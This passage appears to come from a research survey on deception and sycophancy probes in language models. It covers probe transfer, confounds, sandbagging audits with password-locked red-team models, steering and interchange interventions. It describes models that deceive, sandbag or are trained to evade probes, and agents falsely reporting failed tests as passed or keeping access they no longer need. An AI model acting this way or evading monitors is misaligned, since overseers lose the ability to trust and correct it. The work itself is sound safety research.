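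The two differences have a cosine of only 0.1, so comparing directions would be equally misleading. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) makes this kind of comparison with sparse probes, which use only a few entries of the activations. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of those entries. Three question-answering datasets shared more than 30%, and probes did transfer between them. Low overlap may well explain why the other probes failed to transfer, but it doesn't show that the model has no common truth variable. In the example, a sparse probe limited to one entry would choose the second entry in A and the third in B, so the two probes would have no overlap.

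Yoo and Skapars appear to have found a probe that missed a common signal. As described earlier, their probe for role-played lies did much better on insider trading and sandbagging once they restricted it to a few principal components. Probes trained directly on the new datasets, using only the first 100 components, scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information was already present.

They then tested which components transfer. Choosing the components with the most variance did much worse than the best selection on the two harder datasets. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily gave about the same result as the full probe, so the probe had been relying on components that didn't transfer, much as the probe in the example relies on the second entry.

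A language model could find some of the useful components without any data from the new contexts. It read the role-play examples that activated each component most and least, described how they differed, and rated how likely the component was to help in other contexts. Restricting the probe to the 19 components with the highest rating raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

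The descriptions suggest that the common signal might be evasive wording. One component contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and another responds to the hedged, defensive language of public relations. Because the probe reads an average over the reply, it may detect this wording rather than a decision to deceive, though that is still useful for a monitor.

There may also be more than one such signal. The search selected five components for more than one dataset, but none for all three and none for both insider-trading datasets. This doesn't prove that the signals are separate, because the search adds whichever component helps most at each step and might have reached similar scores with a different set. But several partly overlapping signals would explain the selections at least as well as a general one.

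### Four hypotheses about deception in Gemma 3

Kumar tested more systematically why deception probes fail, using Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Before collecting data, Kumar set out predictions for four hypotheses. Deception might be represented by a single direction, a subspace with several dimensions, or a cone, in which case a direction could indicate deception without its opposite indicating honesty. The fourth hypothesis was that probes only detect entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token.

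The three datasets covered instructed false answers, role-played deception, and replies from the MASK benchmark that contradict the model's own beliefs. In the largest model, every probe was essentially perfect on its own dataset but scored between 0.147 and 0.774 on the others. When Kumar reduced the activations for instructed lying to their first principal component, the AUROC dropped to between 0.609 and 0.804, but with five components it was at least 0.908 in every model. Kumar concludes that deception is decisively not a single direction.

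Neither result supports so strong a conclusion. The first principal component needn't be the direction that best separates lies from honest answers. Kumar's ordinary linear probes also use just one direction each, and they scored at least 0.998 on instructed lies in all four models. The failed transfer could arise even if all three datasets had a variable in common.

Some transfer scores are also far below chance. The probe for instructed lies scored 0.147 on MASK in the largest model, which suggests that the two datasets share something that accompanies deception in one and honesty in the other.

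Kumar tested whether the choice of layer caused the poor transfer by retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the new dataset. This didn't help on average. The exact figures need some caution because the averages reported for the original layers (0.711 and 0.602 in the two largest models) are well above the averages of the scores in the main transfer results (0.575 and 0.418).

Kumar's test for a subspace had almost no chance of finding one. Kumar took the differences between deceptive and honest activations, flipped the signs of a random selection, and checked whether any principal component of the real differences was larger than in the flipped data. None was. Flipping signs does not change the total spread about zero, because a vector and its opposite are equally far from zero. But principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average, which removes the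 consistent effect of deception from the real data and almost nothing from the flipped data. The real data then has less spread than the flipped data, so its components were very unlikely to be larger. Kumar left the cone hypothesis undecided because it depended on this test.

The conclusion about entropy is much better supported. Across all four models and three datasets, the absolute correlation between entropy and the probe's score never exceeded 0.454, and removing the entropy-related part of the activations lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. Entropy therefore can't be the confound that makes these probes work, although there might be another one.

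### When a joint probe succeeds

A joint probe can succeed by adding up separate features, so the success of Ying and colleagues' jointly trained truth probe was inconclusive. In the example, the joint probe scores almost as well without a common cause (0.933) as with one (0.951).

A joint probe is more informative when it couldn't succeed by adding up the known alternatives. *The Truth Was Never Gone* used a game with this property. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes on every trial, so a probe can't read the bit from the letter.

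One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards for playing well, lied on every rival trial. A truth probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. With an ally, the true value and the answer required by the game are always the same, so the training data doesn't determine which one the probe reads. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that reads the required answer will score close to 0 as a truth probe even if the model still represents the truth. The low score therefore doesn't establish that the model had replaced the truth with the lie.

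A probe trained on trials with both allies and rivals scored 1.000, which shows that the bit's true value could be decoded from the activations in both cases. The true value matches the required answer when the user is an ally and is its opposite when the user is a rival. No weighted sum of the required answer and the user's identity can reproduce that pattern, so the activations must contain something further, most simply the bit itself.

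The joint probe had about twice as much training data, and it may only have read a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. When the model instead had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, the joint probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. That makes simple copying unlikely, although the models lied less reliably in this version of the game.

The game also showed a problem with retraining a probe for every condition. Across 14 versions of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, probes retrained on each version's ally trials scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival trials. A single probe trained on another version scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For one prompt, both probes were perfectly accurate with allies, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986. Someone who saw only the retrained probes' scores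 might have concluded that rewording the prompt reorganised how the model represents truth. This is consistent with Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the training instructions explained most of the variation between their probes.

### Confounds in the training data

Good transfer is suspicious if both datasets share the same confound. In the role-play example, the variables specific to deception are entirely separate, yet the probe from A scores 0.978 in B. Adding role-play to the honest replies too would reveal the problem by lowering the score in B to 0.500. If only the honest replies involved role-play, the score would fall to 0.022.

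*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports tests of both kinds on eight published probes. Models answered factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But the character prompt appeared only with the false answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore also inserted both the true and the false answers after the same character prompt.

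Three further tests turned a possible confound against the truth:

- In the likelihood test, the prompt contains examples that reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable than the true one.
- In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not say so.
- In the obedience test, the user asks for the answer in square brackets. The false answer is in square brackets and the true one is in round brackets.

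The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B. A score of 1 means the probe ranks every true answer as more honest than every false one.

| What the probe learned from | Character prompt with false answers only | Character prompt with both | Likelihood | Belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
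| Role-played characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first row shows the probe design that worked well on insider trading. Its score drops from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers follow the same prompt. On the obedience test, nearly all the older probes ranked the answers in nearly reverse order, which suggests that they score breaking an instruction much like lying. The one exception did well on that test but ranked every pair backwards on the belief test.

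The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data include cases where the system prompt instructs the model to give a wrong answer, so that obedience and likelihood are no longer correlated with truth. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising, but the score of 0.976 is better evidence because the training data contained none of these characters. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, a probe that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the last three tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

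A model playing a flat-earther arguably isn't lying. The researchers define a lie as anything that contradicts what the assistant would say by default, but a probe for the intent to deceive might reasonably ignore role-play that deceives nobody. The probe's failure on the obedience test is harder to excuse, because that test involves no role-play.

Style can also be a confound. Kumar's probes for instructed lying did much worse when the prompt also asked the model to write in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's. The average AUROC was 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 in the 27-billion-parameter one. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, AUROC rose to 0.979 and 0.983, respectively. Kumar takes this as proof that narrow training data caused the failure.

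Most of the improvement in the largest model seems to have come from something other than adding styles to the training data. The second experiment used a different layer, where the original probe already scored 0.921 on the four untrained styles, compared with an average of 0.485 on them in the first experiment. Adding styles accounts only for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983. Every prompt still ordered the model to answer honestly or falsely, so even the improved probe may detect that order.

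### Two sandbagging models with opposite results

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested deception probes on models that a separate red team had trained to resist detection. The red team fine-tuned five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team then had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were both fine-tuned from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges.

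The blue team trained a probe on each model, using the standard instructions to play an honest or a dishonest person. On Cedar, the probe's scores were high on many of the tests. Later analysis showed that they were higher during sandbagging than when the password was present, and that this wasn't just because Cedar got more questions wrong. On Oak, the scores were no higher during sandbagging than with the password.

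Two models with the same origin and the same label for their behaviour thus gave opposite results, but this doesn't show that they sandbag through different mechanisms. The blue team had also checked its probes by openly telling each model to do badly, and Oak's probe score didn't rise even then. The result on Oak is therefore uninformative, because the probe couldn't detect sandbagging even when the model was told to do it.

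To make probing difficult, the red team had trained Oak to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions. Both habits set off the probes, and they also caused false alarms on a harmless model. Another harmless model looked suspicious when the blue team compared its scores with those on a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set. Scores from different models aren't comparable without such a baseline, and a poor one can create an apparent difference between the models.

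Cedar is a reasonably good example of transfer, from an instruction to play a dishonest person to sandbagging that no prompt had asked for. It is less clear what transferred. In tic-tac-toe, the probe tended to give higher scores when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose, the opposite of what a detector of deliberate mistakes should do. Cedar had also learned to sandbag by imitating a weaker model's outputs, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way may have no robust concept of itself as underperforming.

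### Why the best detector may steer badly

Steering seems to help distinguish causes of deception from confounds, since changing a confound that plays no part in producing deception shouldn't change the deception. But a failure to steer doesn't show that a detector tracks a confound. The best detector can steer badly, as Zou and colleagues found for utility, and this can happen even when the variable it tracks does cause the behaviour.

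Suppose that deceptive and honest activations differ by (1, 3) on average, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first entry and 10 in the second. The best linear probe has weights (1, 0.03), so it nearly ignores the noisy second entry. Its AUC is 0.770, compared with 0.593 for the difference of means. But steering adds the direction to the activations, and the noise matters much less there. A push along the best probe moves the activations only 34% as far towards the deceptive average as an equally long push along the difference of means.

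Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three models, each from a different company and with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction avoids noisy entries, and with a very large one it becomes the difference of means. To compare steering fairly, they adjusted the strength of each direction until all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

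In every model, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detection direction was. The best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98 on detection, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, the probes had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, they steered about as well. Most of this exception seems to come from using different texts for detection and steering.

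A direction that detects a behaviour well can still fail to control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction perfectly distinguished invented entities from real ones, but steering with it made fabrication worse. A direction for refusal steered the model well but was a weak detector. Rotating the first direction by 15° towards the second raised refusals from 13% to 60% on a difficult set of questions.

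The secret-bit game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* gave a similar result. In the Gemma model trained to lie, steering with the joint probe's direction made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful, although the probe detected the truth perfectly. In a version instructed to lie, the probe trained only on allies steered more strongly than the joint probe, even though it was far worse at detecting the truth.

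This arithmetic also helps explain why Luikham's probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. Suppose spontaneous deception changes one entry by 3, giving (3, 0), and instructed deception makes the same change but the instruction also changes a second entry by 3, giving (3, 3). With equal noise, a probe trained on spontaneous deception scores 0.983 on instructed deception, and the reverse transfer scores 0.933. Luikham's scores were 0.999 and 0.918. A single common variable and one extra cue can produce much of the asymmetry.

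The steering results are harder to explain this way. A push along (3, 3) moves the common entry only 71% as far as an equally long push along (3, 0), so the instructed vector should steer less well, but it steered better in most of Luikham's tests. Perhaps the part specific to instructions also promotes lying, as one would expect when the instruction is to lie. However, the best steering vectors and the best probes came from different tokens, so the steering and probe results may not concern the same directions.

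Bajwa and Poesio made the most direct comparison of detection and steering for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes. They tried both difference of means and logistic regression in Llama-3.1-8B, each with the last token or a plain average over tokens, and also logistic regression with a weighted average that the probe learned. To measure steering, they had the model read a transcript without the behaviour and asked it whether the behaviour was present. With P as the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

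(P_steered − P_without) / (P_with − P_without)

The table gives results for steering at twice the normal strength on datasets that differ from the training data. An effect of 1 means that steering moves the model's answer all the way to its usual answer for transcripts that do show the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Best detector | AUROC | Best steering direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, plain average | 0.722 | Difference of means, plain average | 0.35 on role-play, 0.05 on a smaller set |
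| High stakes | Logistic regression, plain average | 0.774 | Difference of means, plain average | 1.34 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | Logistic regression, learned average | 0.77 |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detects best and the difference of means steers best, as Sadeghi and Becker's results would suggest. The evidence is weak for deception, though, because the best difference-of-means probe scored 0.696, close behind logistic regression, and on the smaller deception set a difference-of-means probe detected best, with an AUROC of 0.992.

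For sycophancy the pattern reverses, but Bajwa and Poesio suspect their data are partly responsible. A sycophantic reply such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" differs from the candid one only in its last word. A plain average dilutes that difference, while a learned average can give the last word more weight. A direction taken from the last token gave the best detector, but they never steered with it, so the reversal may reflect which directions they tried.

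The result also depends on how one measures steering. When a language model rated the replies that Llama wrote under steering, the ratings for deception moved by at most 1.4 points on a 10-point scale, so steering had changed Llama's judgement of a transcript much more than its behaviour. For sycophancy, the two measures gave opposite results. At normal strength, the difference of means raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42 on arithmetic questions, while its effect on the yes-or-no answer was −0.92. None of the other directions changed the rating much. Judged by the replies, the difference of means was therefore best at both detecting and steering sycophancy, and the reversal disappears. But the coherence rating fell from 9.21 at half strength to 4.17 at normal strength, so some replies rated as sycophantic may have been partly incoherent.

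## What would establish a shared mechanism

Bajwa and Poesio got opposite answers about sycophancy depending on whether they looked at the model's replies or at its judgement of a transcript. A researcher who chooses between such measures after seeing the results can find support for almost any view. It helps to decide beforehand which results would count as evidence of a shared mechanism, and to require stronger claims to pass more tests.

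### Evidence for each kind of claim

To show that a signal is shared, researchers need a probe that works in contexts left out of its training, with confounds matched. For example, if the deceptive replies in the new context follow a character prompt, the honest replies should follow the same prompt. Holding out a whole context is a harder test than holding out a few examples from each, because a probe trained on several contexts can rely on a separate feature for each of them, but not for a context left out of its training.

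To establish that two behaviors share components, the overlap between them has to be greater than their overlap with unrelated tasks. Overlap above chance is not enough, because some parts of a network are active in almost every task. Pandey compared sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B and found that 41 of the top 100 for sycophancy were also in the top 100 for judging true and false statements, which is 269 times the chance rate. But judging statements also shared 32 of its top 100 features with classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so its overlap with sycophancy was only modestly larger.

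The ranking should also reflect how much each component affects the answer, since a head can write a large vector that has little effect on later layers. Pandey's criteria for a shared circuit include a causal check for this reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy and factual lying shared 21 of the top 32 heads when Pandey ranked heads by the size of what they write, but only 3 of the top 15 when the ranking used how much patching each head changed the answer. The overlap in the causal ranking was much higher in two smaller models, at 10 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

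Showing that these behaviours share a mechanism requires an intervention. The researcher finds a direction in one context, changes it in another context without refitting it, and checks that the behaviour changes as predicted. The effect on behaviour must be larger than that of a random intervention of the same size. The model's other abilities must also stay intact, because hiding a defect or acquiring influence takes some competence, so anything that makes a model less capable will also tend to make it less deceptive and less power-seeking.

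The hypothesis of a shared mechanism should predict whether projecting out a direction will raise or lower the behavior, because it predicts very little if either result counts as a success. Pandey trained Mistral-7B to be less sycophantic and then projected out the direction for factual lying, which reduced sycophancy by a further 22%. In Gemma-2-2B the reduction was 42%. A shared mechanism requires this kind of effect across tasks. Yet in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, projecting out the sycophancy direction, which should be closely related to the lying direction, raised sycophancy.

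### Swapping a value between two runs

The most exact test of this kind is the *interchange intervention*, which replaces a value inside one run of a model with the corresponding value from another run. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at some location L, and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. The researcher also runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the activations at L and pastes them into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be

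4 + 5 + 3 = 12

An output of 6 would suggest that nothing later depends on L. An output of 15 would suggest that L already holds the sum of all three numbers. A probe can't distinguish these cases. Geiger and colleagues built a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

The same test could work for deception. A simple hypothesis has two variables: t, what the model takes to be true, and d, whether it will mislead. The model states t when d is 0 and something false when d is 1. In the first run, the model honestly names Canberra as the capital of Australia. In the second, it hides a battery defect from a customer. The researcher copies only the part of the activation that supposedly holds d:

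h_new = h_first − P h_first + P h_second

P projects an activation onto the subspace for d. If that subspace is the first of two entries, replacing the first entry of (3, 1) with that of (−2, 5) gives the new activation (−2, 1). *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure that rotates both activations, swaps the chosen subspace and rotates back.

The model should now name a wrong capital. If it starts talking about batteries, the subspace also carries content. If it still answers "Canberra", the subspace doesn't control honesty in this context. Copying d from one lie into another should change nothing. This makes the test stricter than steering, because an interchange sets the value of d, whereas steering adds the same push whatever the value already is.

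The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) defines as how often the altered network and the hypothesis give the same output. For a yes-or-no variable such as d, this score can be misleadingly high for a useless subspace. If half the runs are honest, d has the same value in half of all pairs, so a swap that does nothing still scores 50%. Counting only pairs with different values of d lowers that score to 0.

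*Programmable Semantic Interventions* also points out that researchers normally have to specify a complete algorithm before studying the model. This limitation matters more for deception than for arithmetic, and nobody can write down such an algorithm for power-seeking. In the paper's method, the researcher instead declares which answers a variable is about, such as the two sums an addition gives with and without a carry. For deception, that might mean declaring a true and a false answer to each question and leaving open how the model chooses between them.

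Researchers also have to restrict how they search for the variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on a grammatical task using language models with random weights, which had learned nothing for the test to find. Requiring a linear map avoids this problem. It may also exclude few real variables, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Researchers can further guard against false matches by fitting the map in one context and freezing it before testing it in another, which they need to do anyway to establish a shared mechanism.

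*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes patching, ablation, concept erasure and steering within the same framework, so all four methods can test the same hypothesis, though some test more of it than others. For example, ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a subspace without showing which values the subspace takes or what each value does.

### What a double dissociation can prove

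Double dissociation is evidence for separate mechanisms, but it is less conclusive than *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* suggests. The paper calls it the gold standard in cognitive science for showing that two processes are distinct.

Suppose a single variable in a model drives it to please the user, with one connection to the part that produces agreement and another to the part that produces praise. Cutting the first connection would stop agreement without affecting praise, and cutting the second would do the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet raising the variable would increase both behaviours. The experiment shows that the two routes are separate somewhere, but they could still share a cause. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B, selective effects first appeared around layer 20, so a shared cause could lie in earlier layers,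 although the praise direction was already distinct in those layers.

*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* tested the inference from double dissociations to separate modules by systematically damaging a simple electrical system. It argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically don't reveal what the modules are. According to *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, the inference assumes that the system consists of discrete components with specific functions, and that damage can affect one of them while sparing the rest. The second assumption is doubtful for language models because a steering vector changes the residual stream that every later layer reads.

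Even a single quantity can produce the pattern. Imagine that agreement rises with some quantity and praise falls with it:

| Level of the quantity (invented figures) | Agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 60% |
| High | 60% | 0% |

Starting from the medium level, lowering the quantity removes only agreement and raising it removes only praise.

Dunn and Kirsner (2003) raise this problem in an editorial titled *What can we infer from double dissociations?* In the same issue, Kadlec and van Rooij recommend a stronger pattern from Dunn and Kirsner's earlier work, the *reversed association*, which implies at least two processes. This pattern requires one change that moves both behaviours in the same direction and another that moves them in opposite directions. Lying and sycophancy might both start at 30%, for example. One vector raises both to 50%, while a second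 raises lying to 50% and lowers sycophancy to 10%. If a single quantity drove both behaviours, and each behaviour either only rose or only fell as that quantity increased, both vectors must have moved the quantity in the same direction, because both increased lying. Sycophancy could not then have risen in one case and fallen in the other.

By this standard, the apparently opposite effects of calm on blackmail and sycophancy in Claude are weak evidence for two processes. Even a reversed association would show only that at least two processes are at work, and one of them may still contribute to both behaviours.

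### A grid of twelve datasets

A single experiment could address contexts and concepts together by testing all three concepts in the same four contexts. The situations might look like this:

| Context | Deception | Sycophancy | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | Told to answer falsely | Told to agree with whatever the user says | Told to gain as much control as possible |
| A character in a story | A car dealer hides a fault | A courtier praises a bad poem | A minister plots to take the throne |
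| Pressure from a user | A user wants the model to back up a false alibi | A user insists on a wrong answer | A user urges the model to take charge of a club |
| An incentive in an agent's task | Reports a failed test as passed | Approves a manager's faulty plan | Keeps administrator access it no longer needs |

The negative examples in each cell are replies from the same situations in which the model did not show the behavior. Some replies will show two concepts at once. For example, a model that knows the answer but gives in to an insistent user is both sycophantic and deceptive. A probe could then transfer between the concepts because their datasets overlap, so the researcher should label every reply for all three concepts and compare the concepts on replies that show only one.

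A probe trained on each of the 12 datasets and tested on the other 11 gives 132 scores. Of these, 36 stay within a concept and 96 cross from one concept to another. The 96 divide further, because 24 keep the context the same and 72 change both. Here are three possible outcomes, with invented average AUROCs:

| Outcome | Within a concept (36) | Between concepts, same context (24) | Between concepts, different context (72) |
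|---|---|---|---|
| High within, low between | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Low everywhere | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| High everywhere | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The first outcome would support the names that researchers give their tools, because each concept would have a signal that persists when the context changes and doesn't respond to the other two concepts. The concepts could still share an earlier cause, since training a probe finds whatever best separates its training examples. If only the middle column were high, the probes would be responding to the context, perhaps to the presence of an instruction.

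Low scores everywhere could mean that each label covers several mechanisms. The researcher should first check that each probe works on new examples from its own dataset, because otherwise the low scores show only that the probes are bad. The researcher should then train a probe on three contexts of a concept and test it on the fourth. If that probe scores 0.85, the contexts share a signal that the single-context probes missed because it was weak compared with the cues specific to each context. If it also scores about 0.55, separate signals are the better explanation, though the contexts could still share a signal that nobody has found.

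High probe scores across the whole grid would not be enough to establish a shared mechanism. In all 12 datasets, the positive replies come from a model that has stopped acting like an ordinary helpful assistant, and a probe could score well by detecting only that change. The grid therefore needs a control concept in which the model departs from ordinary assistant behaviour without showing deception, sycophancy or power-seeking.

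Harmless role-play is a good candidate for the control in the grid. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard view in philosophy, on which deceiving means intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, and lying typically means asserting something one doesn't believe. Someone can make false statements without doing either, as when an actor says on stage that he is the king of Denmark and doesn't intend anyone to believe it. The control could be a model that talks like a pirate when told to, plays a wizard in a story, stays in character when a user teases it, and answers customers as a shop's cartoon mascot. The negative examples would be ordinary replies in the same situations.

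If the probes for the three concepts average 0.88 on these control datasets of harmless role-play, the simplest explanation is that they detect role-play in general, and the high scores are weak evidence of anything specific to deception, sycophancy or power-seeking. If the probes average 0.53 on the controls, the three concepts share something that harmless role-play lacks.

Researchers would need more than one control, because each rules out only one alternative explanation. For example, developers train models against deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, so a signal common to all three might mark anything that training discourages. Researchers could test this by checking whether the signal also appears for instructions for picking a lock, which training discourages but which involve none of the three behaviours.

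The grid also has to be large enough. With 100 positive and 100 negative replies in each dataset, a chance-level score of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. If all 132 true scores were 0.5, six or seven measured scores would still differ from 0.5 by more than two standard errors. Averages across the grid are more reliable than single cells, but less reliable than averages of 132 independent measurements, because the scores come from only 12 probes and 12 test sets.

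### The same grid with ablation

A second version of the grid replaces probing with ablation. The researcher takes the direction from one dataset, removes it while the model writes replies in another, and counts how often the behaviour occurs. An erasure method could take out more than one direction if a single one isn't enough. One row of results might look like this, again with invented figures, after removing a direction built from instructed lying:

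| What the researcher measures | Nothing removed | Lying direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports a failed test as passed | 40% | 12% | 37% |
| Model agrees with a wrong user | 35% | 33% | 34% |
| Agent keeps access it doesn't need | 30% | 29% | 31% |
| Model answers ordinary questions correctly | 80% | 79% | 80% |

These figures would be good evidence that instructed lying and false reporting share a mechanism and that the other two behaviours don't depend on it. If agreement also fell to about 10%, the mechanism would extend to sycophancy. If correct answers fell to 50%, the experiment would support neither conclusion, because the model might have become too confused to deceive.

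The two grids can disagree. If probes transfer but ablation has no effect, the model may represent the property without using it, or other components may take over when the direction is removed, as may have happened in Pandey's 70-billion-parameter models. Ablation can only test a behaviour the model already shows. If a model almost never keeps unneeded access, the researcher has to add the direction instead and check whether the behaviour increases. This may give a different result from ablation. Bajwa and Poesio, who only tried to induce behaviours, point out that suppressing one needs its own evaluation.

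Vennemeyer and colleagues ran a small version of this grid on probe scores. They used all their datasets to build a subspace for each of sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, projected it out, and tried to detect each behaviour with its original direction. The detection score for sycophantic agreement fell to about chance after they removed its own subspace, as it had to, because the direction lies inside that subspace. It is more informative that removing the praise subspace made no difference. Removing the genuine-agreement subspace lowered the score only in early layers. Steering also remained selective after they removed the subspaces of the two behaviours they weren't targeting.

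Pairs of datasets that pass the ablation test would then justify the interchange test, which takes more work and requires the researcher to predict particular answers.

### Who decides what counts as one mechanism

Even complete results might leave people disagreeing about the number of mechanisms. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention unavoidably helps decide when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. In the model with a single variable for pleasing the user, for example, two people who agree about every experiment could still count differently. One might start at the variable and count one mechanism with two outputs, while the other starts where the connections divide and counts two mechanisms with the same input. A developer who wants less flattery without less agreement has reason to count two, while someone designing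 an early warning system may prefer to count one.

Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many algorithms can fit the same network, so even when one description of a network passes a causal test, other descriptions may also fit.

The best reply to Craver's argument is that some ways of dividing things into kinds still predict better than others. According to *The Distinction between Psychological Kinds and Natural Kinds Revisited*, the philosopher Richard Boyd held that whether a category is a natural kind depends on whether it supports inductive generalization, meaning inference from observed cases to new ones. *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) describes a related account, on which kinds are the groupings that best support induction and explanation. Craver argues against the idea that mechanisms can objectively settle what the kinds are, so categories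 can still be tested by how well they predict.

Two researchers could apply that test to sycophancy by predicting how an untried steering vector that cuts agreement by 20 points will affect praise. The first treats sycophancy as a single mechanism and predicts that praise will fall by about as much. The second treats agreement and praise as separate and predicts almost no change in praise. If praise falls by 2 points, the second researcher's division predicted the result better, regardless of what either researcher wanted to use it for.

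Testing predictions on new datasets also guards against positing too many mechanisms. A separate mechanism for each of twelve datasets will always fit them at least as well as three shared mechanisms, but it gives no basis for predicting the results on a thirteenth.

A weaker version of Craver's point still holds, because researchers have to choose what to predict and how much error to tolerate. A coarse division may be good enough for monitoring but not for changing one behaviour at a time. In Llama, for example, a single probe detected both factual and opinion sycophancy, but two separate vectors suppressed them better. Describing Llama's sycophancy as one mechanism or as two can be correct, provided that each description comes with the predictions it is meant to support.

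No study has yet run the whole design. The table shows which parts the main studies cover. "Uninstructed" means some test cases show the behaviour without an instruction to produce it. "Intervention across contexts" means a direction found in one setting was used to change the model in another.

| Study | Uninstructed behaviour | Unseen contexts | Intervention across contexts | Control concept | Power-seeking included |
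|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Praise only | Genuine agreement | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Extreme forms only |
| Ying and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Factual answers only | Expectation-inverted statements | No |
| Pandey | Yes | Yes | Two models | Sentiment and topic | No |
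| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other emotions | Blackmail only |
| *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* | Yes | Between subtypes | Between subtypes | No | No |
| Luikham | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Yes | Yes | Yes, with little effect on deceptive replies | No | No |
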